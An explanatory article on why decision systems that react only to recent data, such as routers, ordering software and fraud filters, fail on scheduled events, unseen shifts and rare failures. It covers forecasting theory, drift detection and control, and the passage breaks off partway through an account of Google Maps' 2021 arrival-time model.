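# Reacting to data and anticipating events in deployed decision systems

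## What is the difference between reacting to data and anticipating events?

Navigation apps, stock-ordering software and card-fraud filters decide what to do from measurements of what people have just done. This works well while the near future resembles the recent past, but it can go wrong when conditions change, even if somebody has known for weeks that the change was coming.

Suppose a city announced on its website two weeks ago that a bridge would close for repairs at 18:00 today. At 17:40, traffic on the bridge is flowing normally, and a driver asks for a route. A router that uses only road speeds picks the bridge because it is currently the fastest way across the river. The driver gets there at 18:10 and finds a barrier. The speed data was accurate and only a few minutes old, but the router didn't use the closure notice.

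The speeds are telemetry, which means measurements that a system collects automatically from its users or surroundings while it runs. The router combines readings from many phones into one average speed for each stretch of road, and such combined figures are called aggregate data. A decision system is software that turns data into a choice, such as a route, an order for forty crates of milk, or a refused payment. Most decision systems contain a forecast, even if only an implied one, such as that the bridge at 18:10 will be as it is now. The forecast origin is the moment when the system makes its forecast, and the forecast may not use data from after that moment. The horizon is the period the forecast covers. For the driver, the origin is 17:40, the horizon has to reach at least to 18:10, and the closure falls between those times. *Lift Out, Kick In* (2026), a paper on separating the effects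 of events from the ordinary course of a series, also sorts events by when they start relative to the forecast origin. New events start at or after the origin, while others are already under way and continue across it.

A reactive system bases its decisions only on past and present measurements. An anticipatory system also uses information about the future, such as a calendar, an announcement or a causal model. The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen set a stricter standard, which Soto-Astorga and Letelier explain in *Anticipation and Structural Coupling*. Rosen's anticipatory system contains a model of its surroundings that runs faster than the surroundings themselves, and it changes its present state according to what the model predicts. *Proactive Computing* (2026) similarly describes software as incomplete if it predicts a user's future state without deciding whether or how to act. For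 example, a route planner would fail in this way if it displayed a notice that a bridge was closed but still sent the driver there.

### Two forecasting problems

Williams, Ashok and colleagues (2025), in *Context is Key*, a benchmark of 71 forecasting tasks, distinguish two problems. The classical one is to estimate

P(future | history)

The vertical bar reads "given", so the expression stands for the probabilities of the possible futures, given the numbers on record up to the forecast origin. The other problem is to estimate

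P(future | history, context)

where context is information beyond the numerical history, often text, that bears on the forecast.

Suppose the router's history covers three years of evenings, and the bridge was open at 18:10 on more than 99% of them. The first expression then gives the driver a more than 99% chance of getting across. With the closure notice as context, the chance falls to nearly zero. Both figures can be correct, because only the second takes the notice into account. More history of the same kind would make the first figure more precise but wouldn't help the driver.

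One task in the benchmark concerns a cash machine that customers will be unable to reach during a stated period, so withdrawals will drop to zero. Williams and colleagues wrote the text by hand and, in tasks like this one, altered the numbers to match. This ensures that the context matters, but it doesn't show how often a notice matters in ordinary data. Besides announcing future events, context can describe the series (solar panels produce nothing at night) or explain its past (a recurring dip came from sensor maintenance).

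### Three hard situations

Reactive systems have trouble with three kinds of situation, which differ in who already holds the missing information.

A first occurrence is an event of a kind that appears nowhere in the system's data. For example, an underpass floods for the first time since the city began recording traffic. Nobody knew the date in advance, though a drainage engineer could perhaps have predicted which underpass would flood. The event only has to be new to the data. The same street may have flooded before anyone carried a phone, and a neighbouring city may flood every spring, so general knowledge of how floods affect traffic is often available from other people or records.

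A scheduled event is one whose time is known beforehand, whether or not anyone has entered it into the system. When a concert ends at 22:30, several thousand people want a taxi. The venue's staff, the band and every ticket-holder know the time, usually from a public page, but the taxi company's software needs a way to receive it. Even when a forecaster knows an event is coming, they may still have to guess how large its effect will be, when it will start and what course it will take. *Event Signature Transfer* (Sridhar, Jain and colleagues, 2026) starts from this problem. In one of its cases, the forecast begins on 22 October 2024, two weeks before the US election. The election date was certain, but the size of the surge in public attention had to be estimated. The effect of the bridge closure is easier to forecast because a closed bridge carries no cars.

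An unobserved shift is a change that has begun or been decided on but has not yet affected the recorded data. For example, an employer with 300 staff above a café has signed a lease across town and will move next month, but the café is still selling as many sandwiches as ever. The employer and staff know about the move, and the person behind the counter has probably heard, but the café's ordering software has only the sales figures, which are still accurate. In other cases, the person who knows about the change has good reason to keep it quiet, like a thief who has copied a batch of card numbers but not yet used them.

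These situations overlap. The closure is a scheduled event, and it is also a first occurrence if the bridge has never closed in the router's data. In that case, the router would need a rule for how a closure affects a road, even if it had the notice.

People sometimes act before an event they know about, for example by stocking up before a holiday, and this could show up in the telemetry before the event starts. *Lift Out, Kick In* reports a relevant test on ride-hailing data and sales data from the Rossmann drugstore chain. Its model adjusts the recorded history for the effects of events, and removing upcoming events from that adjustment changed forecasts little on average. This is weak evidence, from two datasets, that recent data contains little sign of events about to start.

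Simulation can measure the value of advance notice more cleanly, because the same event can be run with and without a warning. *Qualified Educational Capacity Planning under Heterogeneous Student Support Needs* (2026) simulates the planning of qualified staff for students who need support, and introduces a new category of need partway through. When the change was announced, the planning program's mean cost was 335, against 339 for a copy with perfect foresight, a difference within the solver's tolerance. Without an announcement, the cost was 419, or 24% above the perfect-foresight figure. These are eight runs on invented data, so the 24% would not carry over to a real school, but the only difference between the announced and unannounced cases was whether the program's forecast included the event.

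*SkillChain-Gym* (Sanoja, 2026) simulates a factory in which a new product requires a skill that no worker has, and every hour of training is an hour lost to production. When the forecast showed the new product in advance, training workers as the need came into view beat all the over-provisioned fixed plans in the test. When the product arrived unannounced, a lean programme of standing cross-training did better. Sanoja describes the programme as insurance, and concedes that the comparison favours it, since the plan already encodes which skills can become critical. Someone had to supply that knowledge, which was not in the production data.

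### Kinds of distribution shift

Machine-learning researchers describe the same failures in terms of probability distributions. A model learns from examples that pair inputs X (the amount of a payment, the hour, the shop) with an outcome Y (fraudulent or honest). Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions that produced the training data and those in use. *Shift Happens* (2021) defines it formally as a change in the joint probability of inputs and outcomes:

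P_old(X, Y) ≠ P_new(X, Y)

Different parts of the joint probability can change. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes while their relation to the outcome stays the same. *Credit card fraud detection using machine learning* (2020) gives the example of buying habits that vary with the season while fraudsters' strategies do not. The model's scores may remain valid, although the model may have been trained on few examples of the purchases that are now most common.

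In prior probability shift, the rate of the outcome changes, but the cases within each class look the same as before. Suppose a pattern appears in 50% of fraudulent payments and 1% of honest ones. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, a payment with the pattern has about a 5% chance of being fraud. If the rate rises to one in 100, the same payment has about a 34% chance. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2018) note in *Adaptive Fraud Detection System Using Dynamic Risk Features* that fraudsters who find a loophole place many more orders, which raises the fraudulent share. As *Shift Happens* explains, the scores are easy to correct with Bayes' theorem, provided that someone can supply the new rate.

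Concept drift is a change over time in the relation between a model's inputs and the outcome it predicts. In credit scoring, the standard example is a sudden change in the economy or loan policy, according to *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021). After such a change, applicants with the same income and record as last year's repay at a different rate.

Usage of the term "concept drift" varies. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), a review, applies it to any change in the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes. Mao and colleagues call a change in P(Y | X), the probability of the outcome given the inputs, "real" drift and other changes "virtual". The tenfold rise in fraud is also real drift by their definition, although no fraudster has changed habits.

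All these definitions compare data from before a change with data from after it, and at 17:40 there are no data yet from after the closure. A speed monitor can at best shorten the detection delay, the time between a change and the monitor's report of it, but the driver needs the report before the change.

### Feedback and feedforward control

Control engineers have their own terms for this contrast, and their term for reacting is feedback. An ordinary thermostat, for example, compares the room's temperature with the desired temperature, then turns the heating on if the room is too cold and off if it is too warm. It starts correcting an error only after the error exists. Åström and Murray (2006) write in *Feedback Systems*, a textbook draft, that "Feedback is thus reactive".

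Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh point out a great advantage of reacting to data, which is that a thermostat works without any knowledge of how a room heats up. It responds to a cold room in the same way whether the cause is frost or an open window. The disadvantage, according to UC Santa Barbara's course slides *Feedforward and Ratio Control*, is that no correction starts until the temperature has already strayed, and a process that responds slowly may never settle at the desired value if disturbances are large and frequent. A house with a heavy concrete floor that takes hours to warm is one example of a slow process.

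Feedforward control acts on a disturbance before it affects the thing under control. LibreTexts' *Feedback control* calls this anticipative control. A thermostat that also reads the weather forecast can start the heating at 03:00 if frost is expected at 06:00. Feedforward control requires information about the disturbance and a model of its effect. Åström and Murray warn that if the model is poor, the correction may be the wrong size or come at the wrong time. Feedforward control cannot correct for a disturbance that nobody measures or predicts, such as a window left open overnight.

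Plants therefore usually run both feedforward and feedback control. In the boiler example from UC Santa Barbara, the feedforward part measures how much steam the rest of the plant is drawing and immediately adjusts the water supply, while the feedback part measures the water level and corrects any remaining error. A router could similarly use the closure notice to keep the driver off the bridge, and live speeds to detect an unannounced accident or repairs that finished early.

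### A matter of degree

Some heating controllers also fall between reacting and anticipating. *Reducing Building Heat Demand Through Intelligent Control* (2026) describes the traditional weather-compensation controller, which sets the heat supply by the current outdoor temperature. It reacts to the weather, but it can adjust the heat before the room cools because cold air takes time to get through the walls. Model predictive control goes further. It combines a model of the building with forecasts of weather and occupancy to plan the heating over the coming hours, and revises the plan as time passes. *User-specified Kelvin-hour budgets within model predictive control for energy-efficient buildings* (2026) describes such a controller in an occupied home whose heat pump normally ran on weather compensation. The first paper cites a field trial in which predictive control used 26% to 49% less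 energy for heating and cooling than a simple on-off controller. Forecasts explain only part of that saving, since the predictive controller also optimised its decisions using a model of the building.

Even plain feedback can look ahead a little. The common PID controller adds a term that extends the current error e along its present slope:

e(t + T) ≈ e(t) + T × de/dt

If a room at 20 degrees is losing half a degree every 10 minutes, a controller with T set to 20 minutes will respond partly to a projected 19 degrees. This projection helps when the temperature is falling steadily, but it doesn't account for heat that will be lost when someone opens a door.

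A router that averages traffic speeds from past Mondays is reactive by definition, because it uses only past measurements, yet it will steer drivers away from the eight o'clock jam before the jam forms. It can do this because rush hour recurs, but it won't anticipate a parade next Monday. *Toward World Models for Epidemiology* (2026) calls forecasts "conditional extrapolations", meaning projections of observed trends under the model's assumptions. Here the assumption is that next Monday will be like past Mondays. A worked example in *TFRBench* (2026), a benchmark for the reasoning behind forecasts, shows how someone might check such an assumption. The plan for forecasting traffic on Sunday 24 April is to use the previous Sunday as a baseline and then check the local sports fixtures. All the games are away, so the baseline stands. On another weekend, the fixtures could have given a reason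 to reject the baseline, which an average of past Sundays could not have done.

Meteorologists compute weather forecasts from past measurements, so even a thermostat that uses a forecast relies on past data. It is anticipatory because it receives the forecast in time to adjust the heating before the weather changes.

Several fields study this question under different names. Research on concept drift is mostly about how to notice a change and adapt to it once it appears in the data. Forecasters use "structural break" to mean a lasting change in the level or behaviour of a series. *TFRBench* applies the term to a drop in a Wikipedia page's traffic, which fell to a much lower level in late June 2016 after a major event had passed. Work on what Williams and colleagues call context-aided forecasting generally starts with the relevant text already in hand, and feedforward control starts with a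 disturbance that somebody can measure or predict. In the bridge example, someone must first find the notice, match it to the right road and get it into the router before 17:40.

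## When is a record of the past not enough?

Learning from past data comes with a guarantee only under certain conditions. Suppose a bank tests a finished fraud model on 10,000 past payments. The chance that the error rate in the test differs from the model's true error rate by more than two percentage points is at most 2 × exp(−2 × 10,000 × 0.02²), or about 0.07%. Gomes, Grzenda and colleagues (2021) state in *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams* that guarantees of this type assume that the joint probability of inputs and outcomes stays fixed and that the examples are independent draws from it. If the probabilities change next month, the 0.07% figure does not apply to next month's payments.

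### Two worlds with the same history

Suppose a bakery has sold about 100 loaves a day for three years. Tomorrow could be an ordinary day when customers want 100 loaves, or a festival could open next door and they could want 300. Nobody has told the baker about the festival, and the sales records up to closing time tonight are identical in both cases.

A program that forecasts from sales history receives the same input in both worlds, so it produces the same forecast, f. The distance between 100 and 300 is 200, so whatever f is,

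|f − 100| + |f − 300| ≥ 200

At least one of the two errors is therefore 100 or more. A forecast of 200 is off by exactly 100 in both worlds, while a forecast of 100 is exactly right in the ordinary world and off by 200 in the other. Choosing f at random doesn't help, because the same inequality holds for the average errors.

The argument requires only that both worlds are possible and that the forecast depends only on the history. It applies to a record of any length and a model of any size, but we can't tell from it how often the bad case occurs. If a festival opens on one day in 1,000, a program that always forecasts 100 has an average error of only 0.2 loaves, which would look excellent in an evaluation. As with the bridge, a forecast of a 0.1% chance of 300 would be correct given the record, but 200 customers would still go without bread on the day of the festival. To do better, the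 program needs information that differs between the two worlds before the baker makes the dough, such as the festival's poster.

In the eighteenth century, the philosopher David Hume raised a more general doubt, now known as the problem of induction. He asked what justifies the belief that the future will resemble the past. The belief's success so far cannot justify it, because that reasoning assumes that what has worked so far will go on working, which is the point in dispute. Hume's doubt applies even to the ordinary day at the bakery. The argument from identical histories is narrower. It assumes that the past is usually a good guide and identifies an error that no method can avoid if it uses the past alone.

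### Impossibility theorems for domain adaptation

Machine-learning researchers have proved a version of this argument for classifiers. Domain adaptation means training a model on data from one setting (the source) for use in another (the target). In *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) mention a spam filter trained on some people's email and then used for someone else. In their set-up, the learning program receives source examples with the correct answers and target examples without them, so it has more information than the bakery's program, which has no inputs from the new setting.

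They study three assumptions that might make adaptation possible:

- The same input has the same outcome probabilities in both settings (covariate shift).
- The inputs have similar distributions in both settings.
- Some single rule, from a limited class of rules, has a low error in both settings.

Ben-David and colleagues prove that covariate shift combined with only one of the other assumptions, similar inputs or a shared good rule, is not enough. For any learning program and any amount of data, there is a target on which, with a probability of at least one half, the program's error is at least 50%, no better than a coin toss. Earlier work had shown that similar inputs and a shared good rule together are enough, even for a very simple learning method.

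The proof uses two possible targets that the learner can't tell apart. The inputs are marks spaced in tiny steps along a line from 0 to 1. Source examples fall only on the odd-numbered marks, and all have the outcome 0. Target examples fall only on the even-numbered marks, and their outcomes are either all 0 or all 1. Because the learner receives the same data in both cases, its error rates in the two cases add up to 100%, so at least one of them must be 50% or more. Covariate shift holds in both cases, because no input occurs in both source and target and so none has two different outcomes, but this doesn't help the learner predict the target outcomes.

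A popular remedy for covariate shift is to re-weight the training data so that examples resembling the new inputs count for more. Ben-David and colleagues give two cases with the same training data and the same new inputs, where re-weighting helps in one and hurts in the other. A program predicts 1 below a single cut-off and 0 above it. In the training data, the outcome is 1 for inputs up to 0.7, 0 between 0.7 and 0.9, and 1 again from 0.9 upwards. The best cut-off is 0.7, which gets 10% of cases wrong. The new inputs all fall between 0.9 and 1, so re-weighting moves the cut-off up to 1. This reduces the error from 100% to zero if the outcomes in that range are still 1, but raises it from zero to 100% if they have changed to 0.

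Ben-David and Urner later showed, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, that even under very strong assumptions the amount of data needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, although most of it can be target data without answers, which is easier to collect. Another approach is to convert the source and target inputs into a common set of features so that they look alike. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives a counterexample in which the features match and the source error is small, but the model still fails on the target.

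These are worst-case theorems, and Ben-David and colleagues grant that domain adaptation works in practice. When it works, it is because the two settings are suitably related. The source data cannot establish that relation, so people need other grounds for believing in it.

### Failures that have not happened yet

A record of the past may also not be enough when conditions are stable but the event is rare. For example, a backup generator has run for 1,000 days without a failure, and its owner wants to know how high the failure rate could still be.

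Painsky (2022), in *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events*, gives the standard derivation. Let θ be the unknown chance of failure on any one day. If the days are independent, the chance of n clean days in a row is (1 − θ)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of θ at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − θ)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × log(1 − θ) = log(0.05), which is about −3. For small θ, log(1 − θ) is close to −θ, so

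θ ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. For the generator, it gives an upper bound of 0.003 failures per day, or about 1.1 a year. A clean record of nearly three years is thus compatible with one failure a year. The owner would need about 10,950 clean days, or 30 years, to bring the bound down to one failure in ten years.

Surgeons face the same problem with new operations. When some surgeons were reporting no deaths from keyhole procedures, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule for series of more than 30 patients. After 100 operations without a death, the risk of death could still be as high as 3%.

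The rule of three gives an upper limit, not a best guess. Pierre-Simon Laplace had earlier estimated the chance that the sun would fail to rise the next day. Painsky describes his method as adding one imaginary observation of every possible outcome. With two outcomes and 1,000 sunrises, the estimate is 1 in 1,002, about a third of the rule-of-three limit. The estimate depends on how many outcomes the forecaster lists, which is awkward when nobody knows all the possibilities.

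*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that if someone treats the upper limit as the risk itself, the pessimism compounds when they combine several such figures. Suppose the generator has ten parts and any one of them can stop it. None has failed in 1,000 days, so each part has an upper limit of 0.3% a day, and the ten limits add up to 3%. But the generator as a whole has also run for 1,000 days without failing, so its own upper limit is 0.3%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues for being "candid" rather than "conservative", by starting from what people already know about the risk, such as the record of similar machines, and updating that with the 1,000 days without a failure. This uses knowledge from outside the generator's own record, so the estimate is only as good as that knowledge.

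The bound also has to be larger to cover many possible events at once. Painsky cites a 2006 New Zealand report that counted 58 new cancer cases among Māori women and girls under 30. The report tracked 75 types of cancer, and 38 of them did not appear. For one type chosen beforehand, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 5% of cases. The usual correction for covering all 75 types together raises the bound to about 13%. Painsky's own method, which doesn't require a count of the possible types, gives about 9%.

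### Kinds of event that nobody has recorded

A company's incident log raises a related question: how likely is it that the next incident will be of a kind that is not in the log? Painsky traces the best-known answer to the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, who worked on it while trying to break the Enigma cipher in the Second World War. The Good-Turing estimate is

chance of a new kind ≈ (number of kinds seen exactly once) / (number of observations)

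If a log holds 2,000 incidents, and 40 kinds of incident appear in it exactly once, the estimated chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is 40/2,000, or 2%. If you take each incident out of the log in turn and check whether the other 1,999 include its kind, 40 of the 2,000 have no match. Each of those 40 would have been a surprise to someone who had only the rest of the log, so 2% is a reasonable guess for the next incident too.

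The estimate depends on a small number of rare cases, so it is unstable when the sample is small. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) works through 15 answers that a language model gave to one question about oil producers. Three of the answers occurred once, which gives an estimate of 3/15, or 20%, close to the 21% assumed as the true value in the example. If one of those three had instead repeated the most common answer, the estimate would have dropped to 13%. Changing a single entry in the log of 2,000 incidents could move the estimate by no more than 0.1 percentage points. The paper's correction pulls the estimate towards 50%, which reflects ignorance of the true value, when answers that occur only once make up much of the evidence.

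Looking further ahead is harder. The Good-Toulmin formula, which Vipulanandan and colleagues also describe, estimates how many new kinds will turn up in a further batch of observations. For the next 200 incidents in the log, it predicts about four new kinds. The formula works well for batches up to the size of the existing sample but can become unstable beyond that. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) cites a proof that no estimator of the unseen share can be reliable for every possible distribution, however much data it receives.

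Both the rule of three and the Good-Turing estimate assume independent draws from one fixed distribution. The generator's 1,000 days may not include any above 35 degrees, in which case its clean record is weak evidence of how it will perform in a heatwave. Neighbouring days are also alike, so 1,000 days may contain only three summers' worth of evidence about heat. The incident log has the same problem if the company installs new software on Monday. The 2% estimate comes from incidents with the old software, and the share of new kinds might be 30% in the first week.

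A deliberate opponent breaks the assumption even when the company's own systems don't change. Gomes and colleagues describe malware classifiers that have to deal with families nobody has yet identified. Malware writers have a strong incentive to produce something that isn't in the log. Even when conditions are stable, the Good-Turing estimate gives only the chance that something new will happen, not what it will be or when it will come.

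### How long does it take to detect a change?

A system that cannot foresee a change may still be able to detect it quickly. The classic method is CUSUM (cumulative sum), which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in the 1950s. It needs descriptions of the readings before and after the change.

Suppose the bakery's daily sales average 100 loaves with a standard deviation of 10, and the baker wants to know if the average has risen to 110. After each day, the program calculates how much more probable that day's sales are under the new average than under the old one, and takes the logarithm. For bell-shaped data with these figures, the result is simply (sales − 100)/10 − 0.5. Sales above 105 give a positive score and sales below 105 a negative one. The program adds the score to a running total, and if the total falls below zero, resets it to zero:

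S_today = max(0, S_yesterday + log(p_new(x) / p_old(x)))

It raises an alarm when the total reaches a fixed threshold. Six days might go like this:

| Day | Loaves sold | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 104 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 112 | +0.7 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 96 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 4 | 118 | +1.3 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 109 | +0.4 | 1.7 |
| 6 | 115 | +1.0 | 2.7 |

The reset matters because the score averages −0.5 on ordinary days. Without the reset, the total would be about −500 after 1,000 ordinary days, and it would take years to climb back up after a real change.

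Lowering the threshold gives faster alarms but more false ones. According to *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015), a threshold equal to the logarithm of γ keeps false alarms at least γ observations apart on average. For an average of at most one false alarm per 1,000 observations, a threshold of log(1,000), or about 6.9, is enough.

Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, studied how well any procedure can do under such a limit. Lorden's criterion is the average delay in the worst case, meaning that the change comes at the least convenient moment after the least helpful run of readings. The bound on that delay is roughly

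delay ≈ log(γ) / KL

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how different the new distribution is from the old and equals the average score per observation after the change. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) explains the formula by noting that the false-alarm limit requires log(γ) units of evidence and each new observation supplies KL units on average. *Quickest Change Detection for Unnormalized Statistical Models* (2023) notes that CUSUM is the best possible procedure by Lorden's criterion. This holds provided that both distributions are known and the observations are independent.

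For bell-shaped data whose average shifts by d standard deviations, KL equals d²/2. A shift of one standard deviation gives a KL of 0.5 and a detection delay of 6.9/0.5, or about 14 observations. A shift of half a standard deviation gives a KL of 0.125 and a delay of about 55 observations, so a change half as large takes four times as long to detect. A shift of two standard deviations takes between three and four observations to detect.

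The formula becomes exact only as false alarms become very rare. At one false alarm per 1,000, it somewhat overstates the delays, because a threshold of 6.9 produces fewer false alarms than that. By a standard approximation, a threshold tuned to exactly one per 1,000 would reduce the delays to roughly 10 and 30 observations.

Real detectors are often much slower than the theoretical minimum, because nobody has an exact description of the data after the change. Itkin tested detectors that read a language model's output one token (a word fragment) at a time and raise an alarm when the model starts making things up. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the formula gives a minimum delay of 1.3 tokens. The best detectors took 11 to 13 tokens on the cases they caught, and they caught fewer than a third. With misses included, their delay was 56 to 66 tokens. A plain CUSUM that assumed bell-shaped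 data took 41 tokens on the cases it caught.

Monitoring many things at once delays detection further. If each shop in a chain of 500 bakeries averages one false alarm per 1,000 days, the chain gets one every other day. To reduce that to one per 1,000 days across the chain, each shop must average 500,000 days between false alarms (γ = 500,000). The natural logarithm of γ is then 13.1, so a shift of one standard deviation takes about 26 days to detect. The added delay is modest because delay grows only with the logarithm of γ.

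A monitor does not help with an unobserved shift, such as the café's departing customers. Even when a monitor detects a shift almost immediately, it can be too late. The festival's 300 loaves are 20 standard deviations above the average, so one day's sales would set off any alarm, but the baker would already have sold out by then.

### Monitoring the inputs alone

CUSUM needs readings that change when the thing it monitors changes. For many decision systems, the most important reading is whether past decisions were right, which can arrive late. Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, puts the label delay in fraud detection at 30 to 180 days. Companies therefore often monitor the inputs, which are available immediately.

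One common measure is the population stability index, or PSI. It sorts cases into bands, such as income groups, and compares each band's share of cases now with its share in the training data:

PSI = sum over bands of (new share − old share) × log(new share / old share)

If two income groups were equally common in the training data and now make up 75% and 25% of applicants, the PSI is about 0.27. Solozobov reports a common rule of thumb that any PSI above 0.2 counts as drift.

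Solozobov tested four monitors on 1.37 million loans from the lending platform Lending Club, covering 11 years. Two used the PSI, one for the inputs and one for the model's scores, and two tracked how certain the model's predictions were. When Solozobov altered the applicants' characteristics, the monitors responded strongly, and the PSI for the inputs rose by as much as 1.84. When Solozobov changed only which loans defaulted, none of the four readings changed in any period.

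The zero was certain in advance because nothing the monitors measured had changed, and Solozobov presents the test as a check of that fact. The argument from identical histories applies here too. When concept drift changes only how often similar applicants default, the inputs and the model's scores are the same as if nothing had happened, so no calculation on them can reveal the change. Such a monitor can detect concept drift only if the inputs also change, for example if the recession that causes the defaults also lowers applicants' stated incomes.

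Input monitors also raise alarms about harmless changes, because with enough data a statistical test will detect differences too small to matter. Solozobov cites a study of deployed supply-chain models in which every test for a change in the inputs was highly significant, but none of the changes mattered to the business. An alarm is a reason to investigate, and a lack of alarms is weak evidence that the model still works.

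### When a new policy changes the pattern

In the cases so far, the change came from outside, but sometimes the people using a forecast cause it. Robert Lucas made this point about economic policy in 1976, in what is now called the Lucas critique. Economists had used data recorded under past policies to estimate how people behave, and then used those estimates to predict the effects of new policies. Lucas objected that people take policy into account when they decide what to do, so a new policy can change the relationships used to predict its effects.

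The usual example is inflation and unemployment. In older data, higher inflation went together with lower unemployment, partly because people hadn't expected the inflation. Once a government regularly aims for higher inflation to reduce unemployment, workers and firms come to expect it and build it into wages and prices, and the gain in employment shrinks or disappears.

Suppose a shop normally sells 100 bottles of shampoo a day and 180 on days with a surprise discount, so its software estimates that a discount adds 80 sales. The manager then starts offering the discount every Friday. Regular customers soon learn to wait for it, so Friday's sales are still 180 but Thursday's fall to 60. The real gain is 40 bottles, half the estimate. The estimate was correct for surprise discounts, but the software couldn't learn how regular discounts differ because the shop's records contained none.

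Collecting more data under the old policy would only make the figure of 80 more precise. The shop could try the Friday discount in a few branches first, or use a model of why customers buy when they do. Theorems link reliability under such changes to causal models. Lucas's argument does not show that relations always break when a policy changes. For example, a discount on milk might shift fewer purchases because milk doesn't keep. The shop's manager also knows the date of the change, which is an advantage over the baker with the festival.

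### Can a long history reveal hidden causes?

A record of the past can contain far more information than it seems to. A record of sandwich sales has no column for the weather, school holidays or paydays, but they all affect sales and so leave traces in the record. A good enough model might infer them from those traces.

A theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens makes this precise. Take a system that follows fixed, smooth rules with no randomness, and whose state needs d numbers to describe it. Takens proved that 2d + 1 successive measurements of one typical quantity are generally enough to identify the complete state. A pendulum shows the idea. One photograph gives its position but doesn't reveal which way it is moving, whereas two photographs in quick succession do. If a camera takes 12 pictures during each full swing, and the swings are small, then

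next position = 1.732 × current position − previous position

If the last two positions were 0 and 0.5, the next two will be 0.866 and 1. This forecast is exact even though the record doesn't include the speed.

In *Chronos-2*, Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2025) present a time-series foundation model of the same name, pretrained on many numerical series to forecast new ones without further training. On 26 tasks with several related series, the model's forecasts were only modestly better when it used the series together than when it treated each one alone. Ansari and colleagues offer Takens's theorem as "one possible intuition" for this result, since a single series with a long enough history may already contain much of what the others would add.

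Takens's theorem is consistent with the argument from identical histories. That argument applies when two different situations have produced the same record, and the theorem describes systems in which this generally cannot happen. For the theorem's reasoning to help a forecaster, the hidden cause must already be influencing the recorded series, the rules must stay the same, and the noise must be low enough for the cause's traces to be detectable. The history must also be long enough to include similar states, so that the model can learn what followed them. Tides, machines and the daily cycle of electricity use come fairly close to meeting these conditions.

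A council's decision to close a bridge leaves no trace in traffic speeds until the barrier goes up. The same is true of the festival and the office move that takes away the café's customers. Other hidden causes leave a faint trace beforehand. If the staff above the café had already started working from home while their offices were packed up, sales might have dipped a little, and a long record of other offices moving out could have shown what such a dip means.

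Chronos-2 made its largest gains on 42 tasks with covariates, which are extra inputs such as promotions or the expected supply of wind and solar power. These gains suggest that the history of the main series didn't contain everything useful. The tasks mix covariates known only for the past with covariates known for the future, so the gains don't isolate the value of advance notice.

### When is a fast reaction good enough?

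A system often doesn't need foresight if a change lasts much longer than the delay in detecting it. Suppose a road sensor reports once a minute and a slowdown of one standard deviation takes 14 minutes to detect. If the slowdown lasts three hours, the router is wrong for about 8% of that time. If it lasts ten minutes, the alarm comes after traffic has recovered. The interval between readings matters just as much, because collecting 14 readings takes more than three months if they are weekly sales figures.

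A delay in responding to a change can also do little harm. If a new office brings the bakery 10 extra customers a day and the program takes 14 days to detect the change, the bakery misses 140 sales. At a profit of one dollar a loaf, this is a one-time loss of 140 dollars, and paying someone to read planning notices every week would cost more. A thermostat that lets a room cool by half a degree before it responds also does no lasting harm, since it can correct the temperature within the hour.

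Some events, such as road accidents, come without warning, so a router has to rely on live speeds to avoid them. But waiting for data is a poor choice when the first mistake could be serious or permanent. The router's first reading of a flooded underpass may come from a car that reaches it in the dark, and later readings won't help that driver.

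## Why do navigation systems misjudge closures, crowds and emergencies?

The router in the bridge example used only current road speeds. Real navigation apps use more data than that. The best-documented one is Google Maps. In 2021, engineers at Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind published the design of the model that estimated the app's arrival times. The design is no longer current, and the model was only one component of the app, but it shows how far ahead a model can predict using traffic records alone.

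### How Google Maps estimated arrival times in 2021

*ETA Prediction with Graph Neural Networks in Google Maps* (Derrow-Pinion, She and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that estimates how long a drive will take on a route that another part of the app has proposed.

The engineers divided roads into segments, on average 50 to 100 metres long. They joined about 20 consecutive segments into a supersegment, a stretch of one or two kilometres that many drivers follow. About a million supersegments covered most motorways, main roads and popular short cuts. For quieter streets, the engineers used simpler models that treated each segment separately.

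For each segment, the model receives live and historical traffic data. The live data are average speeds and travel times in 17 two-minute windows, covering the past 34 minutes. The historical data are averages over the past 17 weeks for that weekday and time of day, in five eight-minute windows before the request and seven after it. With the seven later windows, the model can predict a rush hour that has not started. For a request at 16:30 on a Tuesday, they include the usual Tuesday speeds up to 17:26.

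The model is a graph neural network. It treats each segment as a point linked to the next and updates its description of each point using the neighbouring points, so slow traffic at one end of a supersegment can affect the estimate for the other end. It outputs a travel time for the whole supersegment.

A driver takes time to reach the later parts of a route, so the engineers trained a separate model for each of five horizons: 0, 10, 20, 30 and 60 minutes ahead. Suppose a driver will reach a supersegment in 25 minutes. If the 20-minute model predicts a crossing time of 120 seconds and the 30-minute model predicts 180, the app uses the midpoint, 150 seconds. It adds this to the journey time so far to get the starting time for the next supersegment, and repeats the process until the destination.

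In Sydney, the new model cut the number of bad estimates by more than 40% compared with the previous system. An estimate counts as bad if it misses the actual travel time by more than a set threshold. Derrow-Pinion and colleagues also compared the model with plain averages on past trips. These are the typical errors for Los Angeles, in seconds per supersegment:

| Method | Starting now | Starting in an hour |
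|---|---|---|
| Live speeds alone | 47.6 | 79.3 |
| 17-week averages alone | 53.4 | 60.2 |
| Google's model | 40.3 | 49.9 |

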